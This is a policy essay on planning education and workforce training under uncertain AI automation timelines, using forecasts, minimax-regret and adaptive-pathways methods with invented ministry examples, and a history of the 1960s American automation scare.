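# Designing education and workforce policy under uncertain AI automation timelines

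## Why education decisions outlast AI forecasts

Governments use education and workforce policy to decide what schools teach, how many university and apprenticeship places to fund, how many doctors to train, and which adults get public money to retrain. Each decision rests on a guess about the jobs that will exist when the training ends. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that guess harder, because researchers disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most human work, and economists disagree about how that would affect jobs and wages. American governments faced a version of this problem during the automation scare of the 1960s, and hospitals faced another in 2016, when a prominent AI researcher advised them to stop training radiologists.

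An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated ability or take over a stated share of work. Lead time is how long it takes from a policy decision until the first people trained because of it enter the job market. Lead times run from months to about 15 years and rarely change, while AI timelines can move by years within a few months.

### How long training takes

A short course lasts from a few weeks to several months, so a subsidy that a ministry announces in January can put people into jobs the same year. An apprenticeship, which combines paid work with training, usually takes one to four years, and employers need some months to open the places. A new four-year degree takes about five years to produce graduates, because the university must first win approval, hire lecturers and recruit students. Training a hospital consultant, the most senior grade of doctor in British hospitals,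 takes about 15 years from the decision to pay for one more student: five or six years of medical school, two of general hospital training, then roughly five to eight in a specialty.

It is harder to say when a new school curriculum takes effect. Writing it and preparing schools takes two or three years. Pupils who are then in their last two years of school leave with a little of it, about five years after the decision. The first pupils taught it from age five to 18 leave about 15 years after the decision.

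Closing a degree course takes as long as starting one. If a government withdraws money from a course in early 2027, the students who enrolled in autumn 2026 will still graduate in 2030. The training also has to last for a career. Someone who graduates at 22 in 2032 and retires at 67 will work until 2077.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the AI company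 Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had given a probability under 4% to such a large speed-up happening so soon.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In late 2025 one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed back his expected date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) from about 2027 to about 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. By spring 2026, his median date (the date by which he sees an even chance)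 for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. These dates refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series. Still, a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2025 saw the group's timelines lengthen and then shorten before the end of the third semester.

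Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by the podcaster Patel (2026) on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as the median for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree about how far AI could keep improving itself if the stock of computer chips and real-world data stayed fixed. Better AI might find ways to use that stock more efficiently, which would yield better AI again, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop will probably run far, but Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too thin for high confidence in that.

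The best-known survey of AI researchers is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who conducted it in 2023 and published the results in 2025. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a similar survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 forecasts are now out of date because they predate the advances of 2026.

Much of the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 probably comes from the survey's wording, since one question asked about tasks and the other about occupations. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that the later date includes the time the economy needs to deploy the technology, but that looks doubtful. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, told respondents to the question about tasks to "think feasibility, not adoption", and it treats the question about occupations as one of feasibility too. AI Impacts'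 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both sets of answers and finds a 20% chance of feasible full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual researchers disagreed widely, and the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

The time line below sets these forecasts beside the lead times, for a decision that a government takes at the start of 2027.

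| Year | Who first reaches the job market | What forecasters place there |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | People from a short course (lead time under 1 year) | Lifland and colleagues: AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, likely |
| End of 2028 | Apprentices on the shortest programmes (about 2 years) | AI better than any human expert: about 20% (Erdil), over 50% (Kokotajlo) |
| 2031 | Apprentices on the longest programmes (about 4 years); school leavers with two years of a new curriculum (about 5 years) | |
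| 2032 | Graduates of a four-year degree (about 5 years) | |
| 2040 | | Erdil's median for full automation |
| 2042 | Hospital consultants; school leavers who had the new curriculum from age five (about 15 years each) | |
| 2047 | | 2023 survey: median for machines that beat humans at every task |
| 2116 | | 2023 survey: median for full automation of labour |

A government that pays for a short course can check the results against AI forecasts almost at once. But if it enlarges a medical school today, the first extra consultants will qualify two years after the median forecast of Erdil, the sceptic in the debate over AI timelines.

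### Three questions inside one forecast

A single forecast date tends to mix three things: when AI can do a task, when employers adopt it, and what then happens to jobs and wages. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction, and point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The gap between stages varies. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that AI will keep gaining abilities and expects future jobs to be radically different, but holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

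People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about its effect on jobs such as paralegal work, which involves preparing documents and research for lawyers. In a hypothetical example, two economists agree that by 2030 AI will do 60% of the paralegal hours on a typical case and that every law firm will use it. Each case then needs 40% of the hours it needs today. One economist thinks people hire lawyers when they must, whatever it costs, so the number of cases stays the same and 60% of the jobs disappear. The other thinks high fees now keep most people with a legal problem away from lawyers, and that cheaper work will bring in two and a half times as many cases. Since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, no jobs disappear. With three times as many cases, employment grows by a fifth. Wages are a separate question, because they depend on whether the remaining 40% of the work takes more or less skill than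 the old job.

The disagreement shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If AI does 95% of the work on each case, the number of cases has to rise twentyfold to keep employment constant, and few economists would expect that.

Real economists behave much like the two invented ones. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public to predict the American economy under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers while matching their current cost and reliability. Economists on average gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet their median growth forecast stayed close to past trends, mainly because they expect slow and uneven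 adoption.

Asked to assume the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. The middle 80% of the economists' combined forecasts ran from below 45% to almost 65%. Karger and colleagues found that more of the experts' disagreement came from different beliefs about what each scenario would do to the economy than from different beliefs about how likely each scenario was. The panel included only about 60 economists. The scenarios described only AI's abilities, so respondents had to guess both how widely AI would be adopted and what effects adoption would have. The survey therefore can't show which of these guesses economists disagree about more.

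Sarma and colleagues conclude that labour and education policy can wait for visible economic effects, such as falling wages or displacement (the loss of a job because the work itself disappears or moves), whereas security policy has to respond to capability as soon as it exists. That seems right for short courses, but it is much weaker advice for degrees, because a ministry that waits for clear evidence and then acts gets its first graduates five years later and its first consultants 15 years later. Clear evidence may itself take years to arrive, since the early data on young workers in exposed occupations already conflict. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this. They want governments to build retraining capacity and unemployment insurance in advance, and they warn that displacement could be too sudden and widespread for retraining, moves to other jobs and the growth of new industries to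 absorb. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

### What eighteen months of forecasts can settle

One response to uncertain forecasts would be to find out who forecasts well and follow them. Todd (2026) tried this in October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Most people had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

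Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

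That evidence should move planners towards earlier dates for what AI can do, but it is weaker than it seems because the forecasters' misses may share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a speed-up that had begun in 2024 would last. His forecasts often landed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend held. If others hedged in the same way, their misses are closer to a single error than to many independent ones. The highest guesses will also look better than they were in any period of acceleration.

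The scored questions also each had a test, a date and a number. Sarma and colleagues stress that skill on such questions may not carry over to a one-time event decades away, for which no forecaster has a track record. Their review cites an older study of 95 AI predictions, in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

Forecasts about jobs have an even thinner track record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, but being right about a period without much change gives little idea of who will be right about 2040.

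### Deep uncertainty and two kinds of skill

A school that doesn't know how many pupils will fall ill next winter can look at past winters and plan for a range. Deep uncertainty is worse because the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how the system works or how likely each outcome is. Both problems apply to AI timelines. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds of a feedback loop, and Karger's economists disagree about how an economy would respond to the same AI. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

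Averaging the forecasts doesn't help much. The midpoint between Kokotajlo's dates and Erdil's is in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expects AI to have overtaken every human expert some years before then, while Erdil expects people still to be doing much of the work, so a degree planned for the midpoint suits neither future. Planners can instead compare policies by their regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best choice for a given future, and agree in advance on what would make them change course.

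The content of training matters as much as its length. Most training mixes general skills, such as reading, mathematics and reasoning, which are useful in many occupations, with job-specific skills, which are useful mainly in one occupation or with one tool. A paralegal, for example, learns to read closely and argue from evidence, which would also help a journalist or a tax inspector, and learns one court's filing system, which has little use outside that job. Job-specific skills get people into work quickly but lose most of their value if that work disappears. General skills take longer to benefit people but keep some value when they have to change occupation.

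General skills are not safe from AI, however. Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics, with reasoning close behind, and nobody can now defend teaching mathematics on the ground that machines can't do it. The better argument is that people who read and reason well can learn their next job faster, whatever it turns out to be. As an argument about earnings, this holds if paralegals move into other jobs, but not if AI does nearly all paid work.

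How exposed a decision is to a wrong forecast depends on its lead time and on how job-specific the skills are. A course on one software tool is highly job-specific, but a ministry that backs the wrong tool loses only a few months. A school curriculum takes 15 years to work through, but most of what it teaches is general. Specialist medical training is both long and job-specific, although the early years of science and clinical practice would carry over to other work in health care.

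## How to choose a policy when experts disagree about the odds

The textbook way to choose under uncertainty is to list the possible outcomes, give each a probability and pick the policy with the highest expected value, the average of its results weighted by those probabilities. A ministry that funds degree places can't settle on the probabilities, because nobody can yet show whether Erdil's odds or Kokotajlo's are more accurate.

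Analysts using robust decision-making, a method from RAND, start with the policies on offer and search for the futures in which each one fails. They bring in probabilities late, if at all. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) worked out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for decisions whose effects last for decades. They count disagreement about values, as well as about odds, as part of deep uncertainty. For example, a finance ministry may judge a degree by the tax its graduates pay, students by their own earnings, and a university by whether it fills its courses.

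### Looking for the futures where a policy fails

Analysts first write down the possible policies, the factors policymakers can't control, the measures of success, and how all of these are connected. For decisions about degree places, the factors outside their control include how soon AI can do the work, how fast employers adopt it, and whether cheaper services bring in more customers. Analysts usually put the connections into a computer model.

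The computer then runs each policy through hundreds to millions of futures. If analysts try ten values for each of those three unknowns, they get 1,000 futures, and four policies need 4,000 runs. Analysts only have to judge whether a future is plausible, not how likely it is. Lempert and colleagues advise including too many futures rather than too few, because analysts can discard an odd future after examining it but can't learn from one they never ran. Small sets of scenarios can serve the same purpose, and planners of medical school places in England have used them.

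The results show where each policy does badly. The usual yardstick is regret:

regret of a policy in a scenario = value of the best available policy in that scenario − value of this policy in that scenario

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best alternative would have done, so a policy that loses money has no regret if every alternative would have lost more.

Analysts look at what the bad futures have in common and revise the policy to cope with them, often by adding a rule for changing course. They test the revised policy in the same futures, compare it with the other policies, and repeat the process until further changes stop helping. The aim is a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in many plausible scenarios, though it may be the best in none. Analysts also describe the futures in which the policy still fails, so decision-makers know which risks they are accepting.

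Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, judging the results by four different sets of values. They first tried fixed policies, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", and found none that was robust. They got better results from a policy that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted its efforts every year to meet them, within cost limits. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises that might make it fail. They acknowledge that the exercise was too simple to guide real environmental policy, and it doesn't show that governments using the method make better decisions than governments that don't.

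In later versions, software searches the runs for the few conditions that best separate success from failure. An analyst might learn that a course fails whenever employers adopt AI within five years and demand for the service stays flat. That is more useful to a minister than 4,000 numbers. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions, and warns that seeking predictions can do harm.

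### An invented ministry chooses its degree places

This example and its numbers are invented. A ministry must decide how many places to fund on a new four-year accounting degree. In the slow scenario, AI takes over little accounting work for 20 years. In the medium scenario, it takes over about half, spread over ten years. In the fast scenario, it takes over nearly all of it within three years of the first visible job losses.

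The ministry can fund 10,000 places now, fund none, or fund 4,000 in stages. In the staged option, students spend two general years on economics, statistics, law and writing, and the ministry reviews the job market before they specialise. If employers want accountants, the ministry adds places; otherwise, the students finish in another subject.

The table shows each option's net value in millions of euros, with regret in brackets. Net value is what the graduates add to the economy over their careers minus the cost of training them.

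| Option | Slow | Medium | Fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 places now | 300 (0) | 50 (10) | −250 (250) | 250 |
| No places | 0 (300) | 0 (60) | 0 (0) | 300 |
| 4,000 places in stages | 210 (90) | 60 (0) | −60 (60) | 90 |

The best result in the slow scenario is 300, so the staged plan's regret there is 300 − 210 = 90. Its regret is 0 in the medium scenario, where it is the best option, and 60 in the fast scenario. Its largest regret is 90, compared with 250 for the full 10,000 places and 300 for no places.

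Under minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, the ministry chooses the option whose worst regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. Under a more cautious rule, it would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would then fund no places, because that never loses money, and it would do so even if the fast scenario had one chance in a thousand. Minimax regret avoids this result because regret includes missed gains.

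The staged plan also does well if the ministry does use probabilities. Suppose the medium scenario has a 30% chance and the fast one has a chance of *p*, which leaves 0.7 − *p* for the slow one. The expected values, in millions, are:

- 10,000 places now: 300(0.7 − *p*) + 50(0.3) − 250*p* = 225 − 550*p*
- 4,000 places in stages: 210(0.7 − *p*) + 60(0.3) − 60*p* = 165 − 270*p*
- no places: 0

The staged plan beats funding the 10,000 places when *p* is above 60/280, or about 21%. It beats funding nothing when *p* is below 165/270, or about 61%.

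The odds that Erdil and Kokotajlo give for an intelligence explosion before 2029 (about 20% and over 50%) can serve as rough stand-ins for *p*, though an intelligence explosion is different from the automation of accounting. At 20%, the 10,000 places are worth 115 million and the staged plan is worth 111 million. At 50%, the staged plan is worth 30 million and the 10,000 places lose 50 million. Someone with Erdil's odds would give up only 4 million, in expectation, by agreeing to the staged plan, which someone with Kokotajlo's odds prefers.

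### A rejected option can change the answer

Suppose an official proposes a fourth option, 20,000 places at once, worth 500 million in the slow scenario, −50 million in the medium one and −600 million in the fast one. Its worst regret is 600 million, so the ministry rejects it. But adding it raises the best result in the slow scenario from 300 million to 500 million, which raises every other option's regret there by 200 million.

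| Option | Slow | Medium | Fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 places now | 200 | 10 | 250 | 250 |
| No places | 500 | 60 | 0 | 500 |
| 4,000 places in stages | 290 | 0 | 60 | 290 |
| 20,000 places now | 0 | 110 | 600 | 600 |

The staged plan's worst regret rises from 90 to 290, while the worst regret of funding all 10,000 places stays at 250. Under minimax regret, the ministry now funds all 10,000, although neither option has changed.

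Officials could exploit this. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice once someone adds a suitable new option. All three of the ministry's original options qualify. Someone who wanted no places could propose a scheme that gains 1,000 million in the fast scenario and loses 1,000 million in each of the others. The ministry would reject the scheme itself, because its worst regret would be 1,300 million. But adding it would change the worst regrets of the original options to 1,250 million for the 10,000 places, 1,060 million for the staged plan and 1,000 million for no places, so the ministry would choose no places.

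The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option shouldn't influence the choice among the rest. The economist Charles Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that the effect never leads a planner to choose a dominated option, meaning one that another option equals or beats in every scenario and beats in at least one. He therefore doesn't think it is a good enough reason to give up the rule. Here, the staged plan doesn't dominate the 10,000 places, which do better in the slow scenario. But this doesn't much help a minister who has to explain why a proposal that nobody wanted changed the policy.

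A better defence is that a new option can only have this effect if it is the best in some scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) makes a condition of this kind one of the axioms for its version of minimax regret. In the ministry's case, adding the option of 20,000 places showed that 500 million was attainable if automation is slow. If so, choosing 4,000 places gives up a great deal in the slow scenario, and the ministry has some reason to reconsider. If universities couldn't find the lecturers for 20,000 students, the option was never available and doesn't belong in the table. The ministry should therefore decide which options are feasible before calculating, then repeat the calculation without each extreme option to see whether the answer changes.

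If a ministry minimises its worst regret today and does so again when the review data arrive, the second calculation may lead it to abandon its original plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* presents a version of the rule that prevents such reversals.

Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage knew of. The rule gives a view held by one person as much weight as a view held by everyone else, people can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs, and an unlikely disaster can decide the outcome. For these reasons, they use a looser standard and look for policies whose regret is small across many futures. If the ministry counts the scenarios in which regret stays below 100 million, the staged plan passes in all three before the fourth option is added. Once it is added, the staged plan and funding nothing each pass in two, and the 10,000 places pass in only one.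 But that threshold is arbitrary too. If the ministry accepted regrets of up to 250 million, the 10,000 places would pass in all three scenarios and the staged plan would still fail in the slow one.

### Whether to state the odds anyway

Bayesians hold that rational people express their uncertainty as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. They would blame the ministry's trouble on its use of minimax regret. The expected value of an option doesn't depend on which other options are available, so adding 20,000 places can't reverse the order of the others. They would also say that a ministry that declines to state probabilities still acts as if it held some. With all four options available and the medium scenario at 30%, the 10,000 places have the highest expected value only if the chance of the fast scenario lies between 20% and about 21.4%. Below that range the 20,000 places do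 better, and above it the staged plan does. A ministry that uses minimax regret to choose the 10,000 places is therefore acting as if it held an implausibly precise belief about the fast scenario.

The ministry has no credible source for the probability of the fast scenario. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, studied minimax rules in 1950 because of the same worry. Manski adds that a policy's maximum regret measures how much worse the outcome could be because of ignorance, and that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever turns out to be true. Officials who know which policy they want can also work backwards to a probability that supports it, since a ministry that puts the fast scenario at 15% funds 10,000 places and one that puts it at 25% funds the staged plan.

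Lempert and colleagues take a position between these two. They accept probabilities based on measured frequencies. They think personal estimates work poorly when many unknowns depend on one another but are more useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter. Analysts should then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

That seems the best approach to degree places. Officials who will never agree on one probability may well agree that it lies between 21% and 61%. But if every credible expert gave the fast scenario a 10% probability, the ministry should choose the 10,000 places despite their large worst regret, because their expected value would be 170 million, compared with 138 million for the staged plan.

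Robustness also suits some decision-makers better than others. Lempert and colleagues point out that people unhappy with their position may care most about the few scenarios with very large gains. A poor region that hopes to become a national centre for accounting might sensibly gamble on 20,000 places, but a national ministry usually has more to lose.

### Plans that say when they will change

The staged plan succeeds largely because of the review. Adaptive pathways is a method for designing plans with points like this, where the policy can change. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed it for Dutch water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

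Some planners assume that every policy will eventually stop working. A policy reaches its tipping point when conditions change so much that it no longer meets its objectives, and the date when this happens is its "sell-by date". That date differs between scenarios, and planners need only a rough estimate. They might find that a policy will last about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60. They then draw a diagram like a metro map, in which each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point and transfer stations mark where they can switch to other policies. The map shows how many later options each early choice leaves open.

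Haasnoot and colleagues set out eight steps. Planners describe their goals and the main uncertainties, compare likely conditions with the goals to find the gaps, list possible actions, and estimate a sell-by date for each. They join the actions into pathways and choose a few that suit different views of what matters. They then prepare for the unexpected and write a plan that separates what to do now, including small actions that keep later choices open, from what can wait. Officials carry out the first actions and start monitoring.

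Planners monitor a policy using signposts and triggers. A signpost is a measurement that shows which scenario is unfolding, and a trigger is the value, agreed in advance, at which the policy changes. For the accounting degree, the signpost might be the share of graduates who have an accounting job within six months, and the trigger might be a fall below 60%.

Haasnoot and colleagues describe four kinds of response: defensive actions, which protect the plan without changing it; corrective actions, which adjust it; actions that take advantage of good news; and a full reassessment if the plan's basic assumptions no longer hold. For example, if graduates struggle because employers don't know the new degree, the ministry can publicise it, but if firms have stopped hiring junior accountants, it has to move the student places elsewhere.

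Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores much of the fresh water in the Netherlands. Using four scenarios for climate and population, they estimated that the current plan would be adequate for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten more. They made many simplifying assumptions and call it a first, tentative test. They also quote an older observation that no one can prove a planning method works without a parallel plan to compare it with, and governments rarely carry out two plans at once.

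Education ministries face a harder problem than the Dutch planners, who had about 30 years before their plan needed to change. A new accounting degree might stay useful for 20 years in the slow scenario, but in the fast one it might become outdated before its first students graduate.

### What a review is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The invented ministry can estimate it by comparing the staged plan with 4,000 ordinary accounting places. If value rises in proportion to the number of places, those would be worth 40% as much as the 10,000 places, or 120 million in the slow scenario, 20 million in the medium one and −100 million in the fast one. The staged plan is worth 210, 60 and −60 million in the same scenarios, so its general years and review add 90, 40 and 40 million. With a 40% chance of the slow scenario and 30% for each of the others,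 they add an expected 36 + 12 + 12 = 60 million.

The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the first 4,000 places tend to go to the students who benefit most, which would make the ordinary places worth more than 40%. Companies use more refined versions of this calculation, called real options analysis, to value flexibility in factories and research projects. Dutch planners have used it for water supply.

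The 60 million depends on the review coming after the evidence begins to distinguish between the scenarios, and on the ministry acting on what the review finds. A ministry that would never close a course once universities had hired lecturers for it should count the option to close as worth nothing. Flexibility can also deter the partners a plan needs, since a university has less reason to build up a department whose funding may end in two years. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes claim to be adaptive when they only want to delay a hard choice or leave it to somebody else.

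### When a trigger comes too late

A trigger helps only if the ministry can complete its whole response within the warning time. Suppose it waits for job losses to appear in the statistics. It needs about a year to collect the data, another to change the funding, and four more to teach the first students who enrol under the new policy. The response therefore takes about six years, but in the fast scenario nearly all the work has gone after three.

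Suppose accounting job losses begin in autumn 2030, the data arrive in autumn 2031, and the ministry changes its funding in autumn 2032. Students who start that autumn, in whatever subject the ministry now prefers, graduate in 2036. Accounting work has largely disappeared by autumn 2033. The trigger works as planned, but it doesn't help the students who enrolled in accounting in 2029, 2030 and 2031, who graduate between 2033 and 2035 into an occupation that hardly exists.

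The same sum for other kinds of training, with a year for data added to the usual lead time, gives:

| Training | Lead time | Years from first job losses to first newly trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Short course | under 1 year | under 2 |
| Apprenticeship | about 2 to 4 years | about 3 to 5 |
| Four-year degree | about 5 years | about 6 |
| Hospital consultant | about 15 years | about 16 |

If the change takes three years, only short courses fit comfortably, and the shortest apprenticeships just about do.

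The ministry can cut the delay by changing the course itself. Under the staged plan, students specialise after two years, so those who enrolled in 2029 choose their subject in autumn 2031, just as the first figures appear, and later groups choose after that. The delay falls from six years to three, one for the data and two for the specialist years, and students can react without waiting for the ministry to change anything. This helps only if other subjects still lead to jobs. If AI takes over most office work at once, students gain little by switching from accounting to marketing.

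The ministry could also watch a signpost that moves earlier, such as the number of firms that use AI for whole audits. To help new degree students in the fast scenario, the signpost would have to give at least three years' notice before the first job losses. Earlier signposts give more false alarms, however. If the ministry abandons the staged plan, it gives up 210 million if the slow scenario follows and saves 60 million if the fast one does. Leaving the medium scenario aside, it should abandon the plan only if it is at least 78% sure of the fast scenario, since 210/(210 + 60) is about 0.78. An early signpost would seldom justify that much confidence, so the ministry should use it to call a review rather than to close a course.

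### RAND's advice on workforce policy

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on an AI timeline. Some are worthwhile on any timeline, such as building government expertise in AI and the capacity to test AI systems. Others make sense only on a particular one. Strict near-term safety rules fit a timeline in which powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the workforce fits one in which it is some way off. Sarma and colleagues want governments to be open about the timelines they assume and to revisit them.

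Sarma and colleagues argue that support for research and talent should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is costly. They also advise that labour and education policy can respond to economic effects once they are visible. This is a wait-and-see approach, which by their own classification depends on long timelines, and they acknowledge that it assumes disruption will unfold over years.

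RAND's advice works for short courses if the disruption takes more than about two years from its first visible effects, and for four-year degrees if it takes more than about six. In the medium scenario, where AI automates half of accounting work at a steady pace over ten years, the first graduates of the new policy arrive after six years, when three-fifths of the loss has already happened. They can still move into work with better prospects during the remaining four years, so waiting loses much of the benefit but not all of it. In the fast scenario, RAND's advice doesn't work for degrees at all.

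Degrees also fall under two of RAND's headings. A place on a computer science course adds to a country's supply of talent, which governments should support continuously, but it is also part of education policy, which should respond to the job market. If demand for programmers falls, governments would keep the place under the first principle but reconsider it under the second. A reasonable compromise would be to fund the general part of the course steadily and let the number of specialist places follow the market.

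Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean that planners should revise their longer timelines. In their chapter on strategy, however, they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and when AI crosses one, they argue about what it means.

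Haasnoot and colleagues, by contrast, want the response ready before the trigger is reached, and there is a good case for that when the response is easy to reverse. A ministry could automatically increase funding for short courses when displacement passes an agreed level, and cut it when displacement falls. Closing a degree course is much harder to undo, so a trigger for closure should require the ministry to review the course by a fixed date and publish its reasons.

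Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking mostly what AI can do, and none of their measures counts lost jobs. The closest are workers' productivity and how far firms have taken AI beyond pilot projects. The second may be the most useful of their measures for an education ministry, because firms usually have to adopt AI widely before it can displace many of their workers.

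## The American automation scare of the 1960s

In February 1961, 5.4 million Americans were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. Unemployment had risen from 3.9% in 1947 to 5.7% in 1960. After the recessions of the 1950s, output recovered but unemployment stayed higher than before. According to *MDTA*, a history written at the Department of Labor (Kremen, 1974), union leaders said that steel output had fallen 3% from its 1959 level while steel employment fell 12%, and that the railways cut 10% of their jobs in 1960 while carrying as much freight as in 1957.

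Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Some thought Americans were spending too little overall, so tax cuts or public spending would bring the jobs back. Others, the structuralists, thought the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places, and that extra spending would mostly raise prices. Retraining made most sense on the structuralist view, but politicians could vote for it without settling the argument, because liberals wanted to rescue people from long unemployment and conservatives wanted fewer people on benefits.

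### The training act of 1962

President Kennedy sent Congress a training bill in May 1961 and signed the Manpower Development and Training Act on 15 March 1962. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act* (1962), he said the act would train hundreds of thousands of people who couldn't find work because they lacked the skills a changing economy required. The federal government paid for courses of up to 52 weeks, according to a history by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Department of Labor had to identify occupations that would soon be short of skilled workers and design courses for those occupations.

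Congress argued about who should qualify for retraining. Senator Joseph Clark wanted to limit it to unemployed heads of families over 30 with at least five years of work experience. The administration wanted the Secretary of Labor to decide as conditions changed. The Senate's version, which became the basis of the final act, reserved most living allowances for heads of families with work experience and limited people aged 16 to 21 to 5% of the allowance money.

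From the start, officials meant the programme to help more than workers displaced by automation. Ginzberg (1996), who chaired the programme's advisory committee, recalls in *MDTA and CETA* that Kennedy named three groups at a meeting in September 1962: victims of technological change, poorly educated young people, and older workers who had lost their jobs. Vice-President Johnson told the committee that he had won over conservative southern senators by arguing that the act would help poor Black southerners support themselves, and by promising not to publicise that goal.

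### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964, a group of activists, professors and technologists sent President Johnson an open memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". W. H. Ferry, vice-president of a Californian think tank, started the project and relied heavily on the ideas of the futurist Robert Theobald, according to Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*, an online encyclopaedia entry. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories forecast "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor", as quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*.

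The signatories argued that most people get their income from a job, so if machines can produce plenty with few workers, the economy loses its usual way of sharing out what it makes. They therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. Their argument did not depend on the unemployment rate of 1964. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted this analysis and concluded that capitalism could not solve the problem. A magazine article of the same year, reposted by the Center for Economic and Social Justice (CESJ, 2012), was more dismissive, calling the signatories "far-out thinkers".

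### How the commission handled the disagreement

Congress responded to the wider alarm in August 1964 by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its 14 members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and several company heads. The New York Review of Books noted that only two were economists. The economy was already booming by then, and unemployment had fallen to 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014).

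*Technology and the American Economy* (1966) rejected both the view that jobs were about to become obsolete and the view that nothing was wrong. It blamed high total unemployment on weak demand, but held that technology, which "eliminates jobs, not work", played a large part in why particular people lost their jobs.

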